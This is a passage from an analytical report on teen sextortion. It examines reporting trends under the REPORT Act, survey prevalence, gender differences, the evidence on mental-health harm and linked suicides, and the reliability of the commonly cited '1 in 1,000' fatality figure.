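Part of this rise reflects the REPORT Act, which has required platforms to report online enticement since May 2024; reporting was previously voluntary. Coffren attributes the recent increase in enticement reports largely to the Act. Total enticement reports rose more than sevenfold, from about 187,000 in 2023 to 1.4 million in 2025, while reports of financial sextortion less than doubled. Platforms were probably already reporting much of the financial sextortion they found, so the law changed that count less.

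Half-yearly figures give a rough idea of the Act's effect. Coffren gave totals for the first halves of 2024 and 2025, and the second-half figures are the annual totals minus these. The figure for the second half of 2024 is a range because she put that year's total at more than 33,000, and NCMEC later put it at more than 36,000.

| Period | Reports of financial sextortion |
|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 13,842 |
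| July to December 2024 | about 19,000 to 22,000 |
| January to June 2025 | 23,593 |
| July to December 2025 | about 26,000 |

Reports jumped by roughly 40% to 60% just after the Act passed, then grew more slowly. If the Act caused all of that jump but none of the later growth, it would account for roughly 50% to 70% of the increase between 2023 and 2025. The share could be smaller, since offenders may also have become more active in 2024, or larger, if some companies took a year or more to comply.

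The Act cannot explain why reports more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, before it existed. Publicity could explain some of that increase, because US agencies issued national warnings in December 2022 and February 2023. The Act also does not easily explain the increase in 2026. Forty thousand reports in seven or eight months is about 5,000 to 5,700 a month, compared with about 4,200 a month in 2025. Financial sextortion has most likely grown, though by less than the number of reports has.

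### Has sextortion become more common?

The longest US survey series comes from Justin Patchin and Sameer Hinduja, criminologists who run the Cyberbullying Research Center. The center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* reports that 5% of about 5,000 middle and high school students had experienced sextortion in 2016 and 5.3% in 2019. In May 2025, the rate was 15.4% among 3,500 people aged 13 to 17.

The 2025 sample may have been slightly older, which would raise the rate, but age explains little of the increase. Even if a sixth of the students in 2019 had been 12-year-olds and none of them had been victims, leaving them out would raise the 2019 rate only from 5.3% to 6.4%. Greater awareness may explain more, since a teenager who has heard of sextortion at school is more likely to recognise it in a survey question.

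Thorn's surveys show how much results can change for reasons other than a change in the crime itself. In 2023, 6% of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 told Thorn that someone had threatened them in this way. A year later, Thorn asked almost the same question, and 20% of those aged 13 to 17 said yes, as did 24% of the whole sample aged 13 to 20. The younger children in the 2023 survey explain part of the gap. But even if none of the 9- to 12-year-olds had been victims, the rate among teenagers in 2023 would have been only about 11%, assuming equal numbers at each age, and a rise from 11% to 20% in one year is hard to believe. Thorn points out that the question came at the end of the 2023 survey and near the start of the later one, when respondents were probably paying more attention. Thorn also weighted its sample to match the census but does not describe selecting people at random, and it recruited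 minors through their parents or carers, which may have discouraged some from answering frankly.

Growth in financial sextortion cannot account for the whole rise in Patchin and Hinduja's series either. If 22% of victims in 2025 had faced a demand for money, as in Thorn's survey, they would make up about 3.4 percentage points of the 15.4% rate. In surveys from 2016 and 2017, the share was below 10%, or less than half a point of the 5% rate at the time. The extra demands for money would therefore explain about three points of the ten-point rise. But the share of victims asked for money is uncertain. A 2023 survey by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, put it at 48%, in which case the extra demands would explain about seven points.

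The Australian figure falls between the older American ones and Thorn's. Xinhua's *Social media giants failing to address rising rates of sexual extortion* (2026) reports that 11.3% of Australians aged 16 to 18 had experienced sextortion, according to a survey by the eSafety Commissioner and the Australian Institute of Criminology published in 2025. Most estimates from before 2022 were between 3.5% and 6%, and the lowest of these came from Finkelhor and his co-authors' study of young American adults. There has probably been a real increase, since several independent surveys and the CyberTipline count all point that way. It is less certain that the rate has tripled, and 20% is probably too high for American teenagers.

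### Why hotlines see mostly boys and surveys see many girls

In the CyberTipline analysis, 90% of the victims of financial sextortion were boys aged 14 to 17. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner received more than 2,000 complaints about sextortion in the second half of 2025, most often from men aged 18 to 24. In Britain, boys make up the great majority of sextortion cases at Report Remove, a service run by the helpline Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation. Children can send it sexual images of themselves, and it uses hash matching to keep the images off platforms.

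In Thorn's survey, 21% of girls and 19% of boys aged 13 to 17 reported sextortion. The gap was wider among respondents aged 18 to 20, who reported on their childhood (36% of women and 24% of men). LGBTQ+ respondents reported sextortion nearly twice as often as others (38% against 21%).

The contrast arises mainly because hotlines mostly publish figures on financial sextortion, while surveys ask about threats made for any purpose. NCMEC received more than 80,000 sextortion reports of all kinds in 2025. Financial cases made up over 60% of all sextortion reports if that total includes them, and nearly 40% if it does not. In Thorn's survey, only 22% of victims had faced a demand for money.

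The difference in demands explains only part of the gap. If equal numbers of boys and girls suffer sextortion, and offenders ask 36% of the boys and 13% of the girls for money, boys would make up about 73% of financial victims, not 90%. The rest of the gap may come from how cases reach the CyberTipline. Platforms file most sextortion reports, and Thorn found that a clear majority came from Instagram. A company can more easily spot an account that sends sexual messages to hundreds of strangers than a former boyfriend who threatens one girl. It also cannot see threats sent by text message, and 39% of the victims in Thorn's survey who were threatened through technology received some threats that way.

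In Thorn's survey, victims who knew the offender were more likely than those who had met the offender only online to report the person to their school (25% against 6%) and to tell their parents (30% against 19%). If a teacher handles a case of blackmail between classmates, it may not appear in any national count.

Boys do not appear to be much more likely than girls to report sextortion. They were slightly more likely to go to the police (16% against 11%) and slightly less likely to report the offender to the platform (21% against 25%), but both differences could be due to chance. The hotline figures are good evidence that organised offenders target teenage boys, but they are little help in estimating how many girls are blackmailed for images or to keep them in a relationship.

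## What does the abuse do to victims' mental health?

Young people who have suffered image-based sexual abuse report more depression, self-injury and drug overdoses than others, and part of the difference remains after researchers account for in-person sexual abuse. Victims describe a serious effect on their adult lives in about three out of ten incidents. It is less certain how much of the distress is caused by the abuse, because the studies questioned people only once and several of the main findings come from the same American survey.

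### What victims describe

Victims most often report fear and shame. *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people* (Hellevik, Haugen and Överlien, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of people aged 10 to 24 and found shock or fear in six of them and shame in four. Victims also described sadness, self-blame and worry about what would happen next. Two of the studies reported depression, and one reported post-traumatic stress disorder and a panic attack that put the victim in hospital.

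Ten of the 12 studies are qualitative, so they describe what victims said the abuse had done to them but don't measure how often it did so. One study interviewed 17 people, another analysed 157 online posts by Danish girls, a third asked young people about receiving unsolicited pictures, and a fourth looked at bystanders. Hellevik and colleagues scored the quality of 15 studies from 0 to 1 and excluded the three that scored 0.5 or lower. The remaining 12 scored between 0.55 and 0.85.

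Victims' fear can last because copies of an image can resurface at any time. *Understanding the prolonged impact of online sexual abuse occurring in childhood*, based on interviews with adult survivors, found that the abuse had changed how they saw themselves and how they related to friends, family and partners. It also supports earlier findings that victims can remain anxious for years about images being shared.

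The main review on sextortion of minors is *The impacts of sexual extortion on minors* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025), published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body. It covers 12 studies with original data, eight of them American, from 1,738 records screened. Five studies reported fear among victims, five reported shame and three reported anxiety or depression. About three in ten victims had gone to a doctor or mental health professional because of the abuse, according to the two studies that covered this. The studies measured outcomes too differently for a meta-analysis, and some relied on news articles or on school counsellors' accounts of victims.

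Other reviews are less careful. Mento, Praticò and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Violence in Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, conclude that the effects on victims are "devastating". One person selected the studies, and nobody formally assessed their risk of bias. The review was meant to cover work from 2020 to 2025, but several of its 17 studies date from 2017, and one of those is about how violent husbands and boyfriends respond to treatment. The review's conclusion adds little to the interview evidence.

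### School, work, relationships and money

Many victims of sextortion lose friends, and some change schools or move house. The best-known figures come from a survey by Wolak and colleagues (2018) of young Americans who had experienced sextortion, 572 of them as minors. According to Wolbers and colleagues, 46% of those minors lost a relationship with a friend or family member because of it, 13.6% missed or changed school, about 8% had trouble at work and one in ten moved to another area. An earlier Thorn survey found similar rates for school and moving, and 38% of victims in it had closed online accounts.

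These figures describe an older pattern of sextortion. Only 4% of the minors in Wolak's survey faced a demand for money, and more than a quarter received threats for over six months. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 22% of victims faced a demand for money. Rates of moving home and changing school are probably lower in financial sextortion, because a boy blackmailed for one evening by a stranger abroad has much less to gain from changing schools than a girl whose former boyfriend threatens her for half a year.

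The direct costs of financial sextortion are clearer. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, found that children who paid usually sent between $50 and $1,500 before they ran out of money, though some paid up to $10,000. Families also pay for therapy or a move. In Wolak's survey, 7.9% of minors had such costs, about twice the share who faced a demand for money.

Much of the social harm comes from how other people react. Four of the studies that Hellevik and colleagues reviewed reported bullying, and three reported sexual or other harassment. Pupils shamed girls whose pictures circulated and often blamed them for taking the pictures, while boys in the same position mostly got jokes or even praise. In a Belgian study, some groups of teenagers lost interest quickly and did not punish the victim.

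Institutions can add to the damage. All 12 studies in Hellevik's review come from Western countries. Another systematic review, *Image-Based Sexual Abuse Associated Factors*, describes interviews with 27 Nigerian women whose images or videos someone had released or threatened to release. People blamed all of them, often for having had sex before marriage, and some dropped out of school, were expelled or lost their jobs. In the United States, some of the minors whom Wolak and Finkelhor surveyed said that police had considered action against them over their own images.

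### Do victims have more symptoms than other people?

For *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents*, Sciacca and her co-authors surveyed 728 pupils in five Swedish schools in 2019 and 2020, which made it possible to compare depression in victims and their classmates. They asked one question about non-consensual sharing, with four possible answers from "never" to "many times", and 45 pupils (6.5%) said it had happened to them. The pupils also rated 13 statements about their mood over the previous two weeks, which gave each pupil a depression score from 1 to 3.

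After adjustment for age, gender and sexual orientation, each step up the four-point answer scale was associated with a depression score 0.16 points higher (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). That is about 0.3 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. For comparison, girls scored 0.40 points higher than boys. But if the increase is the same at each step, a pupil whose images others had shared many times would score almost half a point higher than one who had never been a victim, a large difference on this scale.

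The abuse explained only about one percentage point of the variation in depression among all the pupils. This is a poor measure of the harm to each victim, because an experience that affects one pupil in 15 cannot explain much of the variation across the whole group. Victims also had slightly lower self-esteem, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. With only 45 victims, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

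Sciacca and her co-authors did not adjust for other abuse, which could account for some or all of the link with depression. *The association between child maltreatment and mental disorders* found, using data from the Australian Child Maltreatment Study, that 21.6% of people with no history of maltreatment had a current or past mental disorder, compared with 36.2% of those who had suffered one type and 54.8% of those who had suffered several.

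### Does the link survive adjustment for other abuse?

Most of the evidence on this point comes from the Digital Life Study, a University of New Hampshire survey of Americans aged 18 to 28. Between June 2023 and April 2024, the researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not reveal the study's subject, and screened out people who were unlikely to have exchanged sexual images. Of the 20,795 people who completed the screening, 6,204 gave valid responses to the full survey. At least four papers use this survey, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

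In *Links between image-based sexual abuse and mental health in childhood*, Mitchell, Colburn and colleagues (2025) asked 2,630 people about self-injury, drug overdoses and suicide attempts before the age of 18. Image-based sexual abuse was associated with higher odds of harm after adjusting for in-person sexual abuse and other adversities. Among people from sexual minorities, the adjusted odds ratio was 3.9 for overdose and 2.9 for self-injury.

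The two odds ratios translate into rates differently because overdoses are rare and self-injury is common. If 2% of young people who had not suffered image-based abuse had overdosed, an odds ratio of 3.9 would put the rate among victims at about 7%, nearly four times as high. If 30% of non-victims had injured themselves, an odds ratio of 2.9 would put the rate among victims at about 55%, less than twice as high.

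This is the best evidence that image-based abuse has an effect of its own, but the adjustment is incomplete. The survey's questions about in-person abuse covered only adult perpetrators, so a girl whose boyfriend raped her when both were 16 would not be counted as abused in person. Its adversity scale includes hardships such as serious illness and family homelessness, but not violence. Some of the remaining effect may therefore come from dating violence, bullying or beatings at home.

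People with no history of abuse had to pass the same screening as the victims, so both groups had some likelihood of exchanging sexual images. This reduces the chance that differences between the groups reflect the risks of an active online sex life rather than the effects of abuse.

### Is it as harmful as contact sexual abuse?

Hellevik and colleagues conclude that digital victimisation "can be as harmful" as in-person sexual abuse, and Mento and colleagues also describe the effects as comparable. The main evidence is that victims of both report the same problems, including depression, post-traumatic stress and trouble at school. But these problems could still be more common or severe after one kind of abuse than the other. A fair test has to compare people who have suffered only digital abuse with people who have suffered only in-person abuse.

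*Cumulative determinants of adolescent health indicators* (2025) does this with the same 2,630 people from the Digital Life Study. It divides them into four groups by what happened to them before they were 18 and counts how many of nine social disadvantages, such as skipping meals or living in a dangerous neighbourhood, each person grew up with.

| Abuse before 18 | Share of the sample | Average number of disadvantages | Drug overdose before 18 |
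|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0.76 | 1% |
| Image-based only | 38.3% | 1.30 | 4.1% |
| Contact only | 3.7% | 1.06 | 11.1% |
| Both | 12.4% | 2.89 | 10.5% |

The overdose rate was more than twice as high in the contact-only group as in the image-only group, even though the contact-only group had grown up with slightly fewer disadvantages. Victims of both kinds of abuse did no worse than victims of contact abuse alone. But the contact-only group had only about 100 people and roughly a dozen overdoses, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. The gap between the contact-only and image-only groups was much smaller for suicide attempts, and the paper concludes that the links with the two kinds of abuse are comparable.

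The definitions also affect the result. The image-based category includes pictures that a teenager willingly sent to someone at least five years older, which may lower the average harm. It also includes people who had been sexually assaulted by other teenagers, because the questions about contact abuse covered only abuse by adults, and this may raise the average. The evidence supports the claim that some image-based abuse is as harmful as some contact abuse, but not that the two are equally harmful on average. The overdose figures suggest that they are not.

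About three-quarters of the people who had suffered contact abuse had also suffered image-based abuse, and a quarter of image-based victims had suffered contact abuse. The survey data do not show whether the two happened separately or together, as when an abuser films the assault.

### Could the distress come first?

Some of the depression that surveys find among victims may have begun before the abuse, if unhappy or isolated teenagers are easier targets. The disadvantages in the table are consistent with this, since people who suffered only image-based abuse had grown up with nearly twice as many as people who suffered none. Mento and colleagues describe a study of 169 young adults that linked victimisation to anxious attachment, a strong fear of rejection or abandonment, though abuse can also make people fear rejection.

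All the surveys above are cross-sectional. In the Digital Life Study, both the abuse and the overdose or self-injury happened before age 18, but the answers do not show which came first. Longitudinal studies of teenagers are feasible. One that Mento and colleagues include surveyed 1,431 Spanish adolescents twice, four months apart, but it examined why they exchange sexual messages, not how abuse affects them. Sciacca and colleagues call for longitudinal research on non-consensual sharing.

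The evidence that the abuse caused the harm is stronger for lost friendships, changes of school and fear about images than for depression and other general symptoms, which have many other causes. For example, existing depression cannot explain why classmates insult a girl about a particular picture, or why she closes her accounts after someone posts it.

### Which incidents do the most damage?

*Life impact following childhood Image-Based Sexual Abuse victimization* (Colburn, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,205 incidents that 2,833 people in the Digital Life Study had experienced before they were 18. Victims said that 29% of the incidents had a significant or devastating impact on their lives as adults. The odds of a lasting impact were higher when the victim was younger at the first incident, when the abuse went on for longer, and when someone had taken or shared images without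 consent. Abuse by an adult whom the victim was dating disproportionately harmed young people from sexual and gender minorities.

These differences matter because many studies report one average for everything from a single pressured request to years of abuse. In *Identifying Subtypes of Image-Based Sexual Abuse and their Distinct Incident Characteristics*, Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of most research on adolescents.

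Nearly half of the incidents in the survey, the largest group, were coercive requests, in which someone used threats, force or strong pressure to get a sexual image. *Adolescent Responses to Coercive Requests for Sexual Images* (Jones, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,886 of them. Only 13% involved a threat, so most were persistent pressure rather than sextortion. The young person sent an image in 56% of cases. The paper's percentages imply a share of about 77% when the request came from a dating partner, 52% when it came from a stranger or someone known only online, and 43% when it came from a friend or acquaintance.

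Those who sent an image fared worse on most measures of harm.

| Outcome | Sent an image | Did not send one |
|---|---|---|
| Called the impact significant | 34.2% | 15.3% |
| Average number of negative effects, out of 16 | 3.18 | 2.40 |
| High depressive symptoms when surveyed | 13.8% | 14.6% |

They were also more likely to have skipped school (odds ratio 1.67), seen a doctor or counsellor (1.69), moved house (3.55) and thought about hurting themselves. The estimate for moving house is very uncertain (confidence interval 1.24 to 10.21).

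Jones and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for other differences between the incidents. The requests lasted at least a month in 42% of the cases where the young person sent an image and 17% of the cases where they did not. Colburn and colleagues found that longer incidents do more lasting harm, so part of the gap in harm probably reflects longer pressure rather than sending the image. Earlier abuse is a less likely explanation, because both groups had suffered an average of 3.66 of the eight kinds of childhood abuse in the survey.

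The lack of a difference in current depression is harder to interpret. The extra harm of sending an image may fade by the early twenties, or many other events may have affected people's moods since. It does not show that the abuse had no effect on depression, because everyone in the comparison had faced a coercive request.

### What recruitment through social media does to these findings

The 56% figure is the clearest sign that recruitment affected the Digital Life Study's results. The study selected people who were likely to exchange sexual images, so the figure is probably too high for teenagers in general. In Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn's probability sample, only about one in six of the young people who had faced threats, force or strong pressure had provided an image as a result.

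Even after weighting, boys were the victims in only 1% of the coercive requests and girls in 91%, so the findings provide very little evidence about the teenage boys who make up most of the reported victims of financial sextortion.

Screening may also have removed some of the worst-affected victims. It asked people how likely they would be to send a sexual picture or be asked for one, and *Cumulative determinants of adolescent health indicators* notes that abuse may have made some victims too wary to qualify. But people with a painful experience to report may have been more willing to finish the 25-minute questionnaire. Nobody can tell which effect was stronger, so the 29% figure for incidents with a serious lasting impact could be too high or too low for victims in general.

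### How many victims report little lasting effect?

In adulthood, 29% of incidents had a significant or devastating impact, and the other 71% had a smaller one or none. The results for coercive requests are similar. Victims said that 26% had affected them significantly and about three-quarters had affected them "little" or "somewhat".

These are shares of incidents, and the share of victims with a lasting problem may be higher. About 1,220 of the 4,205 incidents had a serious impact. If each had happened to a different person, 43% of the 2,833 victims would have had at least one such incident. The true share is probably lower, because some people must have reported more than one.

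The share of victims who felt no effect at all is unknown because the published categories combine no effect with a moderate one. In the ten-country survey of adults by Umbach and colleagues, about one victim in 20 wrote in that there had been no impact. This is a rough minimum, since more would presumably have chosen that answer if it had been listed.

Victims who suffer limited lasting effects may still have been harmed at the time. In Jones and colleagues' data, even the young people who refused to send an image reported an average of 2.4 negative effects from a list that included worse grades and trouble concentrating.

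## Does it lead to suicide?

Financial sextortion has contributed to the deaths of at least 36 teenage boys in the United States since 2021. The evidence for this is strong, because many of them died within hours of the first threat. Surveys also find that victims of sextortion report far more suicidal thoughts and attempts than other teenagers, but they can't show how much of the difference sextortion caused. The risk of death for any one victim is very small, and much lower than the often-repeated figure of one in 1,000.

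Suicide rarely has a single cause, and most people who think about it do not die by it. In the United States, anyone in distress can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

### Who counts the deaths

The FBI, NCMEC and journalists have each published totals of suicides linked to sextortion. In December 2022, *FBI and partners issue national public safety alert financial sextortion schemes*, a release from the US Attorney's Office in Oregon, gave an early official count of more than a dozen in the previous year. By January 2024 the FBI knew of more than 20, according to NPR Illinois' *FBI warns about growing threat of sextortion* (2024). At least 14 of these occurred between October 2021 and March 2023. FOX 5 New York's *Sextortion cases led to alarming number of suicides, FBI says* gives "at least 20" for the same 18 months, probably because someone attached the running total to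 the shorter period.

Later totals are higher. *These teenage boys were blackmailed online* (Hale, 2025), a USA TODAY investigation, counted 30 or more deaths since 2021 by combining FBI figures with private cases known to cybersecurity experts. The non-profit newsroom Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported that NCMEC's figure in 2025 was at least 36, and in December 2025 Coffren told the Senate that NCMEC knew of "more than three dozen". *A single message can turn into blackmail* (O'Kelley, 2026), a local television report, gave the same figure in July 2026. Reports of financial sextortion kept rising in those months, so either the deaths slowed or NCMEC had not updated its public total. The highest US figure, 46, comes from *S\*xtortion hits 2/3 of teens*, a Defend Young Minds newsletter for parents, which gives no source for it.

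These totals overlap, so adding them would count the same boys several times. The rise from about a dozen to 36 or more includes new deaths, but investigators may also have linked some earlier deaths to sextortion later.

The official count includes only suicides that someone has linked to sextortion. NCMEC's *Financial sextortion growing crisis* describes its early figure as suicides that law enforcement had been able to connect to the crime. Making that connection often depends on finding the messages. Hale reports that police learned blackmailers had targeted a 17-year-old in Ohio only when they went through his phone. If the messages have disappeared, or the police do not look for them, the death is not counted. NCMEC's *Behind the scenes* says the true number is probably higher, because the reason for a suicide is not always apparent.

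The count also covers only teenage boys in the United States who were victims of financial sextortion. It leaves out girls blackmailed for images, adults, and teenagers whose pictures classmates shared without making threats. There is no worldwide total. Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Sextortion* (2025) describes a talk in which the investigator Paul Raffile also presented deaths in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The Nightly's *Sextortion crisis* reports that Australian police know of several cases there but gave no number.

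### How quickly the deaths followed the threats

Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old from Michigan, received an Instagram message in March 2022 from someone who claimed to be a girl his age. After they exchanged intimate pictures, the people behind the account demanded money. He paid $300, but they demanded more. They kept threatening him after he told them he was suicidal, and he died less than six hours after the first message. In September 2024, a US court sentenced two Nigerian brothers, Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, to 17½ years in prison. Their group had targeted more than 100 other people, at least 11 of them minors, according to Hale.

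Coffren cites two other prosecutions linked to deaths. A Nigerian man received a six-year sentence in October 2025 for cyberstalking and other charges related to the sextortion and death of a young man in Pennsylvania. US prosecutors have charged a man from Ivory Coast over the death of a teenager in North Dakota.

Every parent Hale interviewed said their son had died within 24 hours of the first threat, and NCMEC reports that many of the boys it knows of died within hours. This timing is the best evidence that sextortion contributed, because coincidence cannot explain it. Roughly 2,000 Americans aged 14 to 18 die by suicide each year, or about 9 in 100,000, so the risk on any given day is about one in four million. If three million teenagers have been victims of sextortion since 2021, chance alone would produce less than one suicide on the day the threats began. Even if victims already had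 several times the average risk, chance would explain only a few such deaths.

The speed of the known cases may not be typical. A death a few hours after a barrage of messages is easier to link to them than a death two months later, after the boy has deleted the app, so the count probably includes most of the quick deaths and misses many of the slow ones. Some cases may also leave more time to intervene than they seem to. Wisconsin Watch describes a 17-year-old whose schoolmates told a staff member, the day before he died, that he did not seem himself.

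Coffren says that most of the boys had no known mental health condition and had not previously thought about suicide. Parents told Hale much the same. But some of the boys may have had undiagnosed conditions, since many teenagers hide depression from their parents and never see a doctor about it. A stronger test would be a psychological autopsy, in which researchers interview the family and friends of people who have died, study their medical records, and do the same for a comparison group. Without one, it is reasonable to believe that sextortion can bring a previously well teenager to a crisis, but not to conclude that the boys had nothing else wrong in their lives.

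### What surveys find about suicidal thoughts and attempts

In a May 2025 survey, Patchin and Hinduja asked 3,500 American teenagers about both sextortion and suicide. They published the analysis in *Child Abuse & Neglect* in May 2026. According to Patchin's summary for the Cyberbullying Research Center, sextortion victims were nine times more likely than other teenagers to have seriously thought about suicide, nearly twelve times more likely to have made a plan, and more than nineteen times more likely to have attempted it.

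Patchin's summary does not mention adjusting these multiples for other abuse, depression or anything else. It also does not give the percentages behind them or identify them as risk ratios or odds ratios. The type of ratio makes a big difference to what the figures mean, as the table shows by applying both readings to invented rates among non-victims.

| | Multiple | Assumed rate, non-victims | Victims, if a risk ratio | Victims, if an odds ratio |
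|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously thought about suicide | 9 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Made a plan | 12 | 7% | 84% | 47% |
| Attempted suicide | 19 | 4% | 76% | 44% |

The figures are more plausibly odds ratios. That would put the rates for the whole sample at about 16% for serious thoughts of suicide and 10% for attempts, not far from the 20% and 9% in the US government's 2023 survey of high school students. Given the assumed rates, victims would be about five times as likely to have thought seriously about suicide and eleven times as likely to have attempted it.

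Those would still be very large differences, and sextortion is unlikely to account for all of them. On either reading, the 15.4% of teenagers who had experienced sextortion would make up about two-thirds or more of all teenagers who had attempted suicide. If sextortion had caused most of these attempts, the national rate of attempted suicide should have risen steeply as sextortion spread. But in the government's survey, that rate was about 9% in both 2019 and 2023.

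Careless answers may explain part of the gap. Suppose that sextortion had no connection with suicide, that 4% of teenagers had attempted suicide, and that one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" to everything. In a sample of 3,500, the 539 apparent victims would include 35 of these careless respondents. About 20 of the other 504 would have attempted suicide, so 55 of the 539, or 10%, would report an attempt. The odds ratio would be 2.7 without any real link. Careless answers on this scale could not produce an odds ratio of 19, but they could inflate a smaller one considerably.

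Other abuse, such as bullying or sexual assault, probably explains more. After adjusting for in-person sexual abuse and other adversities, the Digital Life Study found odds ratios of only about 3 to 4 for self-injury and drug overdose among young people from sexual minorities. The comparison is rough because of those outcomes and because the study covered all image-based abuse, but it suggests that a figure of 19 would shrink a good deal after adjustment.

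The order of events is also unclear, because Patchin and Hinduja questioned each teenager only once. The results do not show that sextortion multiplies the risk by 9 or 19, although Patchin describes them as confirming that it is "a potent risk factor for suicide". They do show that victims are a group at high risk, which is a good reason to ask any victim about suicidal thoughts.

### Self-harm among victims

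Thorn asked the 285 victims in its survey what they had done in response to the sextortion, and 15% said they had physically hurt themselves. Because the question was about responses to the sextortion, the answers describe self-harm that came after it. But they rely on victims' own judgement of why they hurt themselves. Thorn also did not ask whether they had wanted to die, and most people who injure themselves do not want to.

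The self-harm rate was 28% among LGBTQ+ victims and 10% among others. The LGBTQ+ group had only 78 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 18% to 38%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Boys and girls had almost the same rates, at 10% and 11%. Thorn's overall rate of 15% therefore implies that more than half of the 19 or so victims in neither group, nearly all of them transgender or non-binary, had hurt themselves. The difference between LGBTQ+ victims and others may come largely from these few people, so it is weak evidence about gay and bisexual teenagers in general.

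Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* (2025) attributes the difference to isolation, because LGBTQ+ young people are less likely to have support offline. A second explanation is that offenders demanded self-harm from them more often. Among LGBTQ+ victims, 18% said the offender had wanted them to hurt themselves, compared with 6% of other victims and 9% of victims overall. Some victims in the survey therefore probably harmed themselves because they were threatened, and not only because they were distressed.

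Some of these demands come from online groups that degrade victims for its own sake, and Coffren says that these groups have also coerced children into suicide. Reports of this abuse to NCMEC tripled between 2023 and 2024, and a fifth of the victims were aged 11 to 13. The groups often look for children who are already isolated, depressed or harming themselves. This would strengthen the association between sextortion and suicidal behaviour in a survey, apart from any harm the offender did. Their earlier vulnerability does not make the offender less responsible for what follows.

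Other minors make such demands too, not only organised groups of adults. In Thorn's survey, 14% of victims who thought the offender was another minor had faced a demand to hurt themselves, compared with 7% of those who thought the offender was an adult. These percentages represent only about 14 and 9 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Why victims may feel trapped

Patchin suggests that four things raise a victim's risk of suicide: fear of prosecution, fear of how parents will react, shame, and loss of control over what happens to the images. Police and parents also point to time pressure. This is a convincing account of how a teenager could come to see no way out, but researchers have tested very little of it.

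Of the ways this abuse might lead to suicide, shame has the most support. In their research review *Sextortion*, Ray and Henry (2025) describe a survey of 2,097 Americans aged 13 to 25, nine in ten of them women, in which victims often felt profound shame, embarrassment and fear. Many told nobody official because they thought they could handle the situation themselves. Other research links shame with suicide risk in general. A direct test would check whether victims who felt more shame were more likely to think about suicide, allowing for how severe the abuse was.

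Offenders encourage victims' fear of prosecution. According to Hale, blackmailers tell boys that they are criminals for sending nude pictures and will end up on sex offender lists. In Thorn's survey, 30% of victims had faced threats to get them into trouble with their family, their school or the police. The fear is exaggerated but has some basis. Patchin told Wisconsin Watch that a teenager who has sent such a picture has technically broken the law and may feel "backed into a corner". Jesse Crowe, who commands Wisconsin's task force on internet crimes against children, said the state generally treats minors as victims when someone uses their images to extort them, but can charge those who make and send images without coercion. Comparing victims in states with harsher and milder laws would show whether the law affects how many seek help.

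Thorn reports that 16% of victims never told anyone, but the true share is probably higher. The 16% includes only victims who took none of the listed actions or who only ignored the threats, so it leaves out a girl who blocked the offender and told nobody. Only 47% of victims sought support offline, so about half may not have told anyone they knew in person. Victims keep quiet because they feel ashamed, fear that the offender will carry out the threat, or expect their parents to take away their phone. If silence adds to the danger, victims who told someone should have harmed themselves less often than similar victims who did not. A simple comparison could mislead, though, because the most distressed victims may also be the ones whose parents find out.

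The evidence that time pressure contributes to suicide comes mostly from the deaths themselves. The boy in Ohio received more than 200 messages in 19 hours. Jill Harkavy-Friedman of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention told Hale that teenagers tend to focus on the present and may act quickly without weighing the risks. Her explanation fits the cases, but the count is more likely to include deaths that came quickly, so the cases cannot show whether faster threats are more dangerous. Thorn's survey does not support the idea. Victims who knew the offender offline usually had longer before the first threat, yet they hurt themselves slightly more often than those who had met the offender only online (17% against 13%). That difference could be due to chance, and self-harm is not the same as suicide.

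Coffren and Patchin have noticed that many of the boys who died were popular, successful and often athletes, and Patchin thinks such boys feel they have more to lose. Offenders may also prefer boys with many followers, because that gives them more people to threaten to contact. Or reporters may write more often about boys whom a whole town knew. Comparing the boys who died with other victims of the same offenders would help tell these explanations apart.

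### Does one victim in 1,000 die?

Defend Young Minds states that sextortion has "a 1 in 1,000 fatality rate", and credits Raffile with the more careful claim that one in every 1,000 reported victims dies by suicide. The figure probably comes from the FBI's count for October 2021 to March 2023, which recorded 14 deaths among 12,600 known victims, or about one in 900. That ratio covers only children whose cases reached federal investigators. Investigators are far more likely to learn of a death than of a case in which a boy simply blocks the blackmailer, so the rate among all victims is probably lower.

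The result depends almost entirely on which victims are counted. The second and third rows below use NCMEC's figure of 36 deaths. NCMEC's reports of financial sextortion from 2021 to 2025 total about 123,600, including 139 for 2021, a figure from Raffile in Children and Screens' *Teen sextortion*. The United States has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17, and if 15.4% of them have experienced sextortion, as Patchin and Hinduja found, there are about 3.2 million victims.

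| Known deaths | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12,600 victims known to investigators, 2021 to 2023 | 1 in 900 |
| 36 | 123,600 reports of financial sextortion, 2021 to 2025 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 36 | 3.2 million victims implied by the survey | 1 in 90,000 |

The ratio of known deaths to reports fell by about three quarters in the few years between the first row and the second, mainly because reports grew much faster than known deaths. Sextortion is unlikely to have become that much less dangerous in that time.

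The calculation based on reports leaves out every victim whose case never reached NCMEC, which makes the risk look too high. On the other hand, several reports can concern the same child, and some may concern children outside the United States, whose deaths would not be in the count. The 123,600 reports could therefore represent fewer victims than it seems.

The survey calculation divides deaths from financial sextortion by victims of every kind of sextortion. If 22% of victims faced a demand for money, as in Thorn's survey, about 710,000 were victims of financial sextortion, and the estimated risk would rise to one in 20,000. The calculation also leaves out teenagers who were victims in 2021 or 2022 but had turned 18 by the time of the survey, so the real number of victims is higher and the risk lower. Careless "yes" answers have the opposite effect, because they inflate the number of victims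 and make the risk look lower than it is.

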